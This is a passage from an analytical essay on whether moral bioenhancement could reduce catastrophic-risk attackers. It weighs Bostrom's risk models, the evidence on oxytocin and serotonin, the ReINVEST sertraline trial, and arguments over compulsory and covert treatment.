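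Doubling the time before a catastrophe offers little reassurance if that time is short. Where the yearly risk starts at 99.97 per cent, the median wait rises from about one month to two. Where it starts at 0.8 per cent, the median wait rises from about 87 years to 173, which might be long enough to develop vaccines or other defences. A yearly risk of 0.8 per cent still adds up to 55 per cent over a century, and halving the yearly risk reduces this to 33 per cent.

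Sotos also points out that averages can mislead. If even one capable person is certain to use the weapon, for example because he acquired the skills for that purpose, the expected survival time is zero, however peaceful everyone else is. Members of the apocalyptic residual are close to this extreme. A treatment that made 179,999 decent scientists slightly more moral would reduce the average P without stopping the one who had already decided to use the weapon.

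### Why the two models disagree

The models' results differ greatly mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what we know. In the second model, q is known. Suppose instead that we have no idea how hard the attack will be, so q could be anything from practically zero to certainty, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 then reduces the average risk by about 7 per cent, almost the same as in the log-uniform model.

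So the dispute is largely about how confident we can be that mass destruction will stay difficult. Someone who is sure it will stay very difficult should expect moral enhancement to reduce a small risk roughly in proportion, while someone who thinks the next discovery could be anywhere from useless to trivially easy to misuse should expect much less from enhancement. Bostrom is also asking about the worst cases, since by his definition a Type-1 vulnerability exists only when the residual makes devastation extremely likely in the world as it is, which means Rq is already large.

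The small-Rq case seems to describe the present better, since no known technology is anything like "easy nukes". The log-uniform model is better suited to inventions that nobody has made yet, which are Bostrom's main worry. But a log-uniform prior reflects our ignorance, and we may learn enough about a particular technology to replace it.

Both models also assume that attackers don't influence one another. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack would make the idea more prominent and so more tempting to others. If attacks inspire imitators, preventing an early one might prevent several more, and reducing the residual would help more than either model predicts.

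By the same arithmetic, a surveillance system that caught half of all attackers would also divide R by two and remove only about 8 per cent of the risk in the log-uniform model. Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on its ability to stop nearly every attacker. Comparing surveillance with moral enhancement therefore means asking which could plausibly reduce the number of attackers from 8,000 to almost none.

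### The people who would have to take it

Moral enhancement can't get close to that number unless potential attackers take it. If 10 per cent of the residual accept a treatment that works half the time, the residual shrinks by 5 per cent, from 8,000 people to 7,600. In the log-uniform model, this removes about 0.6 per cent of the risk. It makes no difference whether everyone else takes the treatment, because they were not going to attack.

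Ten per cent may even be optimistic. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Persson and Savulescu expected in 2008 that the people who most needed moral enhancement would be the least inclined to use it, so they argued at the time that it should be compulsory.

*Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (Rakić and Ćirković, 2016) proposes voluntary enhancement as an alternative to both extinction and a police state. Rakić and Ćirković accept that stopping people from making pathogens in hidden laboratories seems impossible without a drastic expansion of surveillance, which they fear would lead to totalitarianism. The enhancement would aim to give people a longer-term perspective and respect for other people's liberty. However, a person who already wants to end civilisation has no obvious reason to volunteer.

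The proposal would do better if people took the treatment before they became dangerous, since a teenager who will later want to kill millions may not know it yet. If 60 per cent of young people took a treatment that prevented half of such cases, and future attackers were as likely to take it as anyone else, the apocalyptic residual would eventually fall by 30 per cent, to 5,600 people. In the log-uniform model, that would remove about 4 per cent of the risk, much more than 0.6 per cent. But it would take a generation and require a treatment whose effects lasted for decades.

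### Better motives in governments and ordinary people

Moral improvement looks more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. Only a few states may have the means, so changing a few governments could change the outcome. Bostrom observes that the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the two nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks this would be difficult, but easier than changing the minds of almost everybody in the apocalyptic residual.

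However, both sides would have to change, and each would have to know that the other had, because fear alone could still start the war. Inspections and treaties might do more to remove that fear than a private improvement in a president's character would.

For Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which a great many people each do a little harm, Bostrom gives another numerical example. He imagines an action, open to almost everybody, that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. When X is zero, few people take the action. More do as X rises, and Bostrom thinks less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half of humanity. One reason he gives is how little most people donate to global charity, although he allows that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

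Now suppose that people become much more altruistic, so that it takes a gain of 2 per cent of income, instead of 1 per cent, to tempt half of them to take the action. For someone earning $20,000 a year, that is $400 instead of $200. This change prevents a catastrophe only if the action is worth between 1 and 2 per cent of income. If it is worth 3 per cent, at least half of them would still take it.

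The benefit again depends on how widely the possible private gains are spread. If the private gain in the dangerous cases could be from 1 to 100 per cent of income, with equal probability on each order of magnitude, then doubling people's resistance to temptation would prevent about 15 per cent of the catastrophes. That is about twice the reduction in Type-1 risks from halving the residual in the log-uniform model. Low uptake is also much less of a problem, because each ordinary person who takes the treatment reduces the risk a little. But a tax that cancelled the private gain would deter selfish people too.

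### Could better behaviour spread to people who refuse treatment?

Bostrom's estimate covers only the direct effect of having fewer attackers. In a footnote that cites Persson and Savulescu, he adds that making many people slightly more benevolent could also have important indirect effects, because society might settle into more cooperative habits and support stronger forms of governance.

This is plausible for climate agreements and arms control, which need voters' support. Stronger governance could also help against a lone attacker, but only if it included something that stopped him, such as controls on DNA synthesis or better policing. In that case, moral enhancement would make surveillance easier to introduce. But kinder people might be more reluctant to spy on their neighbours, a possibility Bostrom's footnote doesn't discuss.

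*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* describes a more direct way for improvement to spread, by analogy with vaccination. Vaccines also protect unvaccinated people, who become less likely to meet somebody infectious. Once enough people are immune, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the disease dies out. The paper argues that behaviour spreads in a similar way, and cites a workplace study in which one person's rudeness affected both the people who encountered it and others they met later. If enough people took moral bioenhancement, bad behaviour would have fewer chances to spread, and people who had refused it would be surrounded by good examples. A voluntary programme might then work as well as a compulsory one.

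*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* asks whether a moral treatment would have to be compulsory. It openly assumes that people have agreed on what counts as morally desirable, that the treatment reliably promotes it, and that those who take it remain as free as before. Even so, the number of people who would need treatment could be very high. In the simplest models of infection, if each case would otherwise lead to r new ones, the infection dies out only when the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/r. For r = 2, this is half the population. A treatment that worked only half the time would then have to reach everybody, which removes the advantage of a voluntary programme over a compulsory one. Nobody has measured r for the wish to destroy civilisation, and the paper accepts that the threshold may be impossible to identify, or so high that only compulsion could reach it.

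The spread of rudeness is also a doubtful guide to the spread of mass murder. Most people are occasionally rude and can easily become so when someone is rude to them, but very few people who read about a massacre want to commit one. Terrorist ideology does spread from person to person, and the paper mentions researchers who have modelled it as an infection. Moral herd immunity might therefore make it harder for an apocalyptic cult to recruit, which would be valuable if building a weapon took a team of five people a year. It would do much less to stop someone who came to the idea of mass murder alone.

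*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* concedes that herd immunity would not directly prevent individuals or small groups from seeking ultimate harm, so police and counterterrorism agencies would still have to deal with them. The hope is that these agencies would have fewer cases and could concentrate on those. That would make surveillance more manageable, but only if the authorities could identify the remaining cases.

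### Which attackers would better motives change?

How much moral enhancement could shrink the group of people who would cause mass destruction depends on why they want it. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagines a future in which everyone has access to a "doomsday button" and asks who would deliberately press it. Anyone who used it to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead too. Most governments and political terrorists would not want this, because their goals, such as the Irish Republican Army's goal of a united Ireland, require survivors.

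Torres identifies five types of dangerous agent: superintelligent AI, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Biomedical treatment can't improve the motives of an AI. The danger from rogue states comes from a few leaders, much as in the Type-2a case. Most of the apocalyptic residual would probably belong to the other three types.

Idiosyncratic actors have personal reasons for wanting destruction, and Torres suspects that this type has more potential members than any other. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people. They had also planted propane bombs in a cafeteria holding 488 students, but the bombs failed to explode. Torres thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button. Having more sympathy for other people might well have made a difference, if they had somehow acquired it in time.

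It isn't clear that Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a zoning dispute with his town, lacked altruism. In 2004 he covered a bulldozer in armour and spent two hours knocking down buildings, then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some sympathetic residents said he had tried not to hurt anyone. He also believed God had asked him to do it, so he seems to have had a delusion as well as a grievance.

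Ecoterrorists and religious terrorists often believe that they are doing what morality requires. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010, wanted people to stop having children in order to save the natural world. Aum Shinrikyo expected a world war that only its followers and a few others would survive, and hoped its attack on the Tokyo subway would help start it. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres adds negative utilitarians, who believe that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. As the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958, this view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer. Very few people who hold it want to act on that conclusion, but strengthening the conscience of someone who did would not help, because the belief itself would have to change. Torres (2017) argues in *Moral bioenhancement and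 agential risks* that enhancement could make some kinds of malicious agent more dangerous and others less so.

The classification has changed since then. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts dangerous agents by their aims, which may be to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. These aims are largely independent of motives, so one person might want a catastrophe out of hatred and another might want the same catastrophe out of compassion. A treatment that increased sympathy might dissuade only the first.

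No one has reliably counted how many people belong to each type. Suppose, generously, that half the residual act from a lack of sympathy and that a treatment cured all of them. In the log-uniform model, the risk would then fall by about 8 per cent.

Torres gives a more hopeful thought experiment, which suggests that motives matter more than technology, but it depends on everybody in one imagined world being peaceful. The inhabitants of that world are "peaceniks", and almost all of them have access to weapons that could destroy the planet. In a second world, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the people can reach it, but they are psychopaths. The first world seems safer. However, if it had eight billion inhabitants and one in a million was an exception, 8,000 people would want to use the weapons and nearly all of them would be able to.

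Even if everyone became moral, someone could still destroy the world by accident. Torres imagines that 500 people have access to a doomsday button and that each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is over 99 per cent. Torres sees no apparent connection between moral character and avoiding errors, and suggests adding cognitive enhancement because studies have linked intelligence to fewer accidents. This is a little surprising, since Torres argued a few months earlier that humanity's intelligence had multiplied the threats to its survival. The claim about moral character also seems too strong, because a conscientious laboratory worker is probably more likely to follow tedious safety rules. But even if moral enhancement halved each person's chance of a mistake, the risk per decade would still be about 92 per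 cent.

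## Can any drug or other biological treatment make people more moral?

Some psychiatric medicines seem to reduce crime among the patients who take them, and one hormone may slightly change the behavior of distrustful men in a laboratory game. But nobody has shown that a drug, an implant or a genetic method reliably makes healthy people more moral, or that any treatment changes the mind of someone who intends mass murder. The evidence looked more promising when Persson and Savulescu first argued for moral bioenhancement. Much of it came from small experiments on oxytocin and serotonin.

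### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. It also helps other mammals form bonds. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, tested whether it makes people more trusting. They gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo, and 50 minutes later the students played a game for real money. An "investor" and an anonymous "trustee" each started with 12 units. The investor could send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, and the experimenters tripled whatever he sent. The trustee then decided how much, if anything, to send back.

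The 29 investors given oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average, and the 29 given the placebo sent 8.1, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Thirteen investors in the oxytocin group showed the maximum level of trust, compared with six in the placebo group. Oxytocin made no difference when a random device replaced the trustee, so it did not simply make the students more willing to gamble.

The trustees' behavior is more relevant to moral improvement than the investors', because a trustee who returns money gives it up to treat another person fairly. Trustees on oxytocin returned no more than those on the placebo. The investors had only become more willing to risk money on a stranger, and Kosfeld and colleagues warned that selfish people could exploit this. The finding about investors was also statistically fragile. Its p-value of 0.029 came from a one-sided test, which looks only for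 an increase. A two-sided test would have given about 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Later experiments mostly failed to find that oxytocin increases trust. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) reviewed a decade of research, including six failed replications, and concluded that the finding had not held up well. Another line of research, which measured trust by whether people sealed an envelope containing their confidential answers, had produced one of the largest effects in the field. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reported two failed attempts to reproduce that effect, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest one.

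Ernst Fehr, senior author on the 2005 experiment, then joined Declerck, Boone and colleagues in a much larger test, published in 2020 as *Oxytocin and Trust*. They studied 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp and registered their main hypothesis beforehand so that they could not adjust it to fit the results. Some of the men stayed in private cubicles throughout. Others first sat together in groups of eight, because the researchers expected oxytocin to work better on people who had met. Oxytocin did not make the men who had met more trusting. The researchers answer "no" to the question of whether it increases trust in all people and all situations.

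They did notice an increase among men who had scored low on a questionnaire about trust, but only in the anonymous condition. They had not predicted this, so they advised caution. Fehr and two of the others then tested it directly, and their results came out in August 2026. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, they recruited 359 men with a low disposition to trust, and those who took oxytocin handed over about 15 per cent more money than those who took the placebo. When they added data from the earlier study, for a total of 578 men, the increase was almost 17 per cent.

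Kroll, Schruers and colleagues disagree. In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, they report a replication with 211 people, which they combined with data from 321 participants in the 2020 study. They found no increase in trust, regardless of how trusting people were at the start, and the combined data suggested that any effect is too small to interest most laboratories. The setting may explain the disagreement, since the low-trust men in Fehr's studies responded only when the game was strictly anonymous.

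At most, then, a dose of oxytocin leads distrustful men to give about a sixth more money to a stranger they will never meet. This has no obvious connection to how willing they are to hurt people.

### Loyalty to one's own group

Persson and Savulescu want people to care more about distant strangers, but oxytocin may mainly strengthen loyalty to one's own group. *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (De Dreu, Greer and colleagues, 2010) describes three double-blind experiments in which men made decisions that affected their own money, their group's and a rival group's. Men given oxytocin trusted and cooperated with their own group more. They also showed more defensive aggression towards the rival group, but not more offensive aggression.

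The five experiments in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) included word-sorting tests of unconscious bias and dilemmas about sacrificing one person, from either the in-group or the out-group, to save several. Oxytocin increased favouritism towards the in-group and, to a lesser extent, disparagement of outsiders. A 2022 review, *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, concludes instead that oxytocin makes people like their own group more but does not change how they feel about other groups. Even if that is right, oxytocin would not help strangers, and it might do harm in a violent group.

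The same dose may also have opposite effects on different people. *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin* (2026) analysed results from 54 volunteers who received oxytocin or a placebo and then decided how much to donate. Dolan (2026) reports in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* that oxytocin increased donations among men who had experienced more adversity in childhood and reduced them among the others. With only 27 people in each group, this finding could easily fail to replicate, as the 2005 one did. If it holds up, a doctor would need to know a lot about a patient's past to predict whether the spray would make him kinder.

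### Serotonin and fairness

Many antidepressants act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Tse and Bond reported in 2002 that volunteers taking one of these drugs, citalopram, behaved more cooperatively in a game. Other researchers have temporarily lowered serotonin by depriving volunteers of tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin. When Wood and colleagues did this in 2006, people cooperated less in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Crockett and colleagues used the same method on 20 volunteers in 2008, and the volunteers became more likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

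It is hard to say whether the people in Crockett's experiment became better or worse. Someone who rejects an unfair offer gives up money to punish the unfairness. The motive may be spite or a sense of justice, which is one of the two dispositions Persson and Savulescu most want to strengthen. If lowering serotonin makes people less tolerant of unfair treatment, raising it might make them put up with more injustice.

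### A trial with violent offenders

Real conduct is a better test of a drug than games for small sums. *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Australia of 630 men who had at least two convictions for violence and scored high on an impulsiveness questionnaire. All the men took sertraline, a common antidepressant that acts on serotonin, for four weeks. Then 319 continued on 100 mg a day for a year, and 311 switched to a placebo without being told. The researchers counted convictions from court records, so they could follow even the men who dropped out.

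| Men convicted of | Sertraline | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violent offence within 12 months | 22.6% | 22.5% | 1.00 (0.75–1.34) |
| A violent offence within 24 months | 34.5% | 33.4% | 1.03 (0.83–1.28) |
| A domestic violence offence within 12 months | 19.1% | 24.8% | 0.77 (0.57–1.04) |
| A domestic violence offence within 24 months | 28.2% | 35.7% | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |

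Sertraline made no detectable difference to violent offending as a whole. The 12-month interval runs from a fall of a quarter to a rise of a third, so the trial does not rule out a useful effect. Only 58 per cent of each group were still taking their tablets regularly by the tenth week, and about 25 per cent by the end of the year, whereas the researchers had planned for fewer than 4 per cent to stop. ReINVEST is therefore a better test of offering men sertraline than of what the drug does to someone who takes it every day. But a crime-prevention programme could only offer the drug, unless the state forced people to take it.

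The results for domestic violence, which includes breaches of protective orders and damage to property as well as assaults, look better. Over two years, there was one fewer man convicted for about every 13 who received sertraline, which would be a worthwhile benefit if the drug caused it. The reduction was larger among men who took more of their tablets, as expected if the drug worked, but that pattern could easily be chance. Butler and colleagues suggest that sertraline may calm the strong emotional reactions that often lead to domestic violence. However, they had not planned the two-year analysis in advance, and the result of their planned 12-month analysis was not statistically significant.

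ReINVEST also shows why these studies need a placebo group, without which any improvement can look like an effect of the drug. In an earlier pilot study, all the men knew they were taking sertraline, and after three months they were less impulsive, less angry and less prone to assault. In ReINVEST, among the men who filled in the questionnaire again after 22 weeks, impulsiveness scores fell by about 18 points on sertraline and about 19 on the placebo.

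The men may have improved because of the help that came with the tablets. Both groups had regular appointments with nurses and psychiatrists, weekly telephone calls and a 24-hour helpline. Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation*, compared 285 men from the placebo group with 149 who had left the trial after starting the first four weeks. The placebo men committed an average of 0.19 fewer violent offences and 0.37 fewer domestic violence offences over the first year, after adjustment for differences between them and the men who left.

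However, the men who left did not do so at random. Thirty-five per cent of them had spent time in juvenile detention, compared with 21 per cent of the placebo group. The researchers adjusted for this and many other differences, but men who keep appointments may also differ in ways that were not recorded. The nurses and telephone calls may well have prevented more violence than the drug did.

We would have learned little about catastrophic misuse even from a clear success. Butler and colleagues define impulsivity as acting without enough forethought or reacting quickly without considering the consequences. Someone who makes a pathogen has to plan for months, and they have considered the consequences and want them.

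### Treating patients

Swedish registry studies give more encouraging results for people with psychiatric diagnoses. Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and compared each person's periods on medication with their periods off it. During treatment, the crime rate was 32 per cent lower among men and 41 per cent lower among women. Fazel and colleagues (2014) used a similar method with more than 80,000 patients who had been prescribed antipsychotics or mood stabilisers. Violent crime was 45 per cent lower while patients were taking antipsychotics.

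Comparing the same people on and off medication removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as upbringing. It cannot rule out that people take their tablets more reliably when the rest of their life is going well. But the effects are large and concern real crimes committed by tens of thousands of people over several years, so they are probably the best evidence that any drug improves conduct.

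ADHD medication helps people control impulses, so it has the same limitation as sertraline. Antipsychotics are more relevant. Most people with psychosis are not violent, but a few potential attackers act on a delusion, as Marvin Heemeyer seems to have done when he drove an armoured bulldozer through a Colorado town. A drug that removed the delusion might also remove the reason for the attack. This would be ordinary treatment of an illness, and it could help only if the person saw a doctor.

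Evidence about brain stimulation is thinner. In 2018, Choy, Raine and Hamilton gave 81 healthy adults either a weak electric current to the front of the brain or a sham treatment. Those who received the current later rated themselves less likely than the others to commit the assaults described in two short stories. People's predictions about how they would act in an imaginary situation are a poor guide to how they act when drunk and angry, let alone to how a committed terrorist acts.

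Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles for and against the idea. They found that many writers overestimated what was feasible and very few discussed safety or side effects. They recommended that philosophers stop speculating about improving all of humanity and consider how to treat particular patients whose conditions affect their moral behaviour. This advice fits the Swedish registry studies, which found their large effects in people with a diagnosis.

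### Psychedelics and embryo selection

Some philosophers now hope that psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, can make people more moral. These drugs temporarily change the brain's usual patterns of connection, which may help people escape harmful habits of thought. Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, cite writers who report benefits such as more patience, more compassion and a better ability to keep perspective during strong emotions.

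Streicher and colleagues, including Savulescu, published a plan for a review that will collect ethical arguments rather than measure behaviour. They take their criteria from the philosopher Brian Earp, who proposed that a true moral bioenhancer should be biological, do more than turn one emotion up or down, and improve a person across many situations without merely making them cleverer. Earp thinks psychedelics might meet these criteria if people use them in the right way, typically as part of a spiritual practice or another discipline.

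That condition may account for most of the effect. Streicher and colleagues note that psychedelics can make people more suggestible and more vulnerable to abuse by therapists or charismatic leaders. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, gave its followers LSD in initiation rituals. If the drug makes people more open to what their teacher tells them, its moral effect will depend on what the teacher says.

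Genetic methods are even further from use. To choose embryos for their future moral character, a clinic would have to know which genetic variants predict it. The twin studies of fairness that Persson and Savulescu cite do not identify any. Nave and colleagues report that the large studies found no consistent association between variants of the oxytocin receptor gene and greater trust. Butler and colleagues say only that some variants related to serotonin "may be linked" to antisocial behaviour. Even a perfect test would take about 20 years to begin to affect the adult population, and would do nothing about attackers who have already been born.

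### What counts as moral improvement?

All these studies measure something that stands in for morality, such as money sent to a stranger, answers to a questionnaire or convictions in court. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013) that Savulescu and Persson are too quick to call a drug a moral enhancer, because they do not distinguish between changing what people do, changing what they feel, and getting them to act for the right reasons.

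A drug does not make someone more moral just by preventing a bad act or by producing feelings that sometimes lead to good ones. A sedative gas can stop a man in the middle of an assault, but it does not make him a better person. Beer or marijuana can make people feel love where they would otherwise feel indifferent, whisky can give someone the courage to do the right thing, and ecstasy encourages compassion and empathy. If producing such feelings were enough, all of these drugs would count as moral enhancers, and people would have had moral enhancers for thousands of years.

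Sparrow thinks morality, on many accounts, requires people to respond to reasons. If we admire someone for helping a person in need, we assume they would not have done the same if there had been no need. To make people more moral, a drug would therefore have to make them loving only towards what deserves love, and brave only in a just cause. None of the drugs Savulescu and Persson discuss is known to do this.

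Other examples support Sparrow. Streicher and colleagues point out that someone with more empathy might excuse an abuser. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, notes that suicide bombers can be altruistic, since they give up their lives for a cause. Kudlek describes a proposal by Earp and others to enhance instead a "higher-order" ability to recognise when empathy is appropriate and feel more or less of it accordingly.

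This is a better target, but it is much harder to measure. To show that a drug had improved this ability, researchers would have to test people in many situations, including some where the right response was to be less kind, and agree on the right response in each. In the trust game, they would need to know whether a particular trustee deserved trust. Criminal convictions are a more objective measure, but they miss unsolved crimes, and in a dictatorship a brave dissident may have more convictions than an obedient official.

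Somebody who only wants to prevent a catastrophe could fairly reply that none of this matters. If a drug stopped people from releasing a pathogen, few of us would care whether they had refrained for the right reasons, just as the victim of an assault does not care why the sedative gas worked. Sparrow shows that "moral enhancement" is often the wrong name for what a drug does, but the drug could still save lives.

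But his argument also has a practical side, because a treatment that only changes feelings may work in one situation and fail in the next. Sparrow observes that ecstasy would make people behave worse where morality requires them to follow abstract principles or consider people far away. This matters for catastrophic misuse because an attacker might feel great warmth towards the people around him and still work on a pathogen whose victims would mostly be strangers he never sees.

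### Testing a treatment against the wish for catastrophe

Nobody has tested whether a treatment reduces the wish to cause mass death, and a direct test is practically impossible. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, as Bostrom guesses, a trial the size of ReINVEST would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of including even one such person. To expect 100 such people, researchers would have to enrol 100 million participants and then wait to see who attacked.

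Researchers could instead study something more common, such as support for violence among people in prison for terrorism. But prisoners who hope for release have a reason to give peaceful answers, and ReINVEST's questionnaires showed large improvements even in men taking a placebo. They could also check later convictions, though terrorists who want to kill a few people for a political cause may respond differently from someone who wants to kill everybody.

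This uncertainty affects any estimate of how much moral bioenhancement could lower the risk. No experiment supports assuming, for example, that a treatment would work on half of the potential attackers who took it. For attackers whose plans come from a delusion or another treatable illness, the Swedish results give some reason to expect a benefit. For the rest, including those who believe that morality requires the attack, there is currently no evidence that treatment would work on any of them.

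## Would moral bioenhancement have to be compulsory, and would it leave people free?

Moral bioenhancement can stop a lone attacker only if he takes it, and he has little reason to volunteer. For this reason, Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". Rakić and Ćirković, who quote the passage, noted in 2016 that Persson and Savulescu no longer took a firm position on whether enhancement should be compulsory.

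Compulsory education and water fluoridation compel people in different ways. Parents know the law requires them to educate their children, and officials keep registers and pursue families who don't comply. A town that fluoridates its water needs no register, because anyone who drinks the water gets the fluoride. A government could deliver a moral treatment either way, but it would have to watch people much more closely if it relied on them to turn up for treatment.

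The treatment would also have to reach nearly everybody, unless officials could already identify future attackers, in which case they could arrest or watch them and nobody else would need treatment. Even near-universal coverage might not be enough. Suppose 99 per cent of people received a treatment that always worked, and future attackers were as likely as anyone else to receive it. Of 8,000 future attackers, 80 would remain. In the log-uniform model, the risk would fall by about half, or by about 8 per cent if the treatment worked only half the time.

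### Leaving it to volunteers

Vojin Rakić, a bioethicist in Belgrade, argues that people should be free to refuse moral bioenhancement. The philosopher Parker Crutchfield summarises Rakić's reasons in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*. Rakić believes that compulsion would undermine free will, and he counts this loss as a kind of ultimate harm in itself. He also thinks compulsion could make a treatment useless. In his view, oxytocin does people good only when they also reflect on what is right, and forcing them to take it undermines that reflection.

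"Ultimate harm" seems the wrong name for a loss of free will, since people living under a compulsory programme could still have lives worth living and might one day abolish it. Rakić's point about reflection is better, but it doesn't help with someone who would neither take the spray nor reflect.

Rakić and Ćirković hope that voluntary enhancement can save humanity from both extinction and totalitarian rule by creating "post-persons", who have better moral judgement than we do and reliably act on it. They put compulsory enhancement in a grey area between totalitarianism and post-personhood, and they warn against a bias towards survival at any cost.

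Rakić and Ćirković claim only that moral enhancement might make extinction much less likely. Even this is hard to believe where one person can release a pathogen, because post-persons would share the planet with everyone who had declined to become one. They also argue that if post-persons decided it was right to wipe out ordinary humans, that judgement would be morally superior to our wish to go on existing. They consider such a decision unlikely, but deferring to it would be strange in a plan for preventing extinction.

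Crutchfield doubts that volunteers would be enough, for the same reason Persson and Savulescu gave in 2008. A voluntary programme would be more useful to people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts and want help, though nobody knows how many future attackers ever feel this way.

### Treating everyone in secret

Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, the people who receive it should not know about it. The argument goes roughly like this:

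1. Ultimate harm would be so bad that preventing it is worth almost any cost.
2. Nothing can prevent it unless people also receive moral bioenhancement.
3. The treatment is safe and effective.
4. Therefore everyone should have to receive it.
5. Because the programme protects whole populations, we should judge it by the ethics of public health, which permit more restrictions on liberty than the ethics of treating a single patient.
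6. By those standards, a secret programme is better than an open one.

Crutchfield assumes that the treatment is necessary, safe and effective, and mostly leaves the defence of compulsion to others. Crutchfield accepts that, because the conclusion is conditional, a reader who finds secret treatment intolerable can use the same reasoning to reject compulsory treatment altogether.

In Crutchfield's main example, doctors' offices give children the treatment along with their routine vaccines. Neither the children nor their parents know, nothing goes into the health records, and only a few people know about the programme. The treatment might also be delivered through the public water supply or the ventilation systems of public buildings. Crutchfield does not require a government to run the programme.

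Under an open programme, some people would refuse the treatment or miss it, which would make a catastrophe more likely. The state would then have to fine people who refused, exclude them from parts of social life, or in severe cases imprison them. Rich people could afford the fines, and doctors who disapproved might not give the treatment. Nobody can refuse something they don't know about, so a secret programme would need no penalties and would treat everyone alike. Crutchfield concludes that secrecy is better for utility, liberty, equality and fairness. He admits that it is worse for transparency and solidarity, and perhaps for trust, but he thinks these matter less.

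He even argues that secrecy is better for autonomy, because people who know that a drug gave them their new motives may find it hard to think of those motives as their own, and secrecy avoids this difficulty. Hidden influences on moral behaviour are also common. In one experiment that Crutchfield cites, people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post an apparently lost letter. But the comparison is poor, because finding a coin cheers someone up briefly, while moral bioenhancement would be a lasting change to their character that other people had planned.

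The claim about liberty has a similar weakness. A secret programme changes people's motives just as much as an open one, as Crutchfield says. It avoids fines and prison only because it takes away the chance to refuse, and we would not usually say that hiding a constraint from people makes them freer.

Many liberal philosophers hold that a state may coerce people only for reasons it can openly give them (an idea known as public reason). A secret programme cannot meet this standard. It also fails by the standards of public health ethics that Crutchfield relies on. One of the frameworks he uses, by James Childress and colleagues, lists public justification among the conditions a programme must meet before overriding liberty or another value. Crutchfield treats openness mainly as one more value that the others can outweigh. If it is a condition, a secret programme cannot be justified by coming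 out ahead on four of the seven values.

Secrecy would also make mistakes very hard to correct. If the treatment caused seizures in a few children, their doctors would find nothing in the records to explain the seizures. Independent scientists could not check whether it worked, and the public could not remove the people in charge. If somebody replaced the treatment with a drug that made people obedient, hardly anyone could find out.

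Crutchfield concedes that disclosure could damage trust badly enough to destabilise the government, but replies that ultimate harm would destabilise society too. But the loss of trust might itself make a catastrophe more likely. In 2011 the CIA used a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. After the story came out, militants attacked polio vaccinators and some parents refused vaccines. If people learned that doctors had hidden a mind-altering drug in childhood vaccines, many would probably refuse the next vaccine, including one against an engineered virus.

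It is also unclear whether the programme would reach a lone attacker, since some people drink well water and avoid vaccines. Crutchfield replies that most of them still visit public places, and that people entirely cut off from public services usually lack the knowledge and materials to cause ultimate harm. That is reasonable as a general rule, but Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whose home-made bombs killed three people in the United States, lived for years in a Montana cabin without running water. A skilled biologist would be even harder to reach, since anyone able to engineer a pathogen could probably also test the tap water or find a laboratory to test it.

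Keeping the program secret would also require surveillance, because chemists who test water and vaccine makers who check their batches could discover the treatment and tell journalists. Crutchfield suggests that administrators might keep the secret more reliably if they had received the treatment themselves, because they would have a stronger moral motivation to do so. But the treatment could just as easily make them more likely to tell the public, since a more conscientious official might feel obliged to.

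### Trials, free riders and refusal

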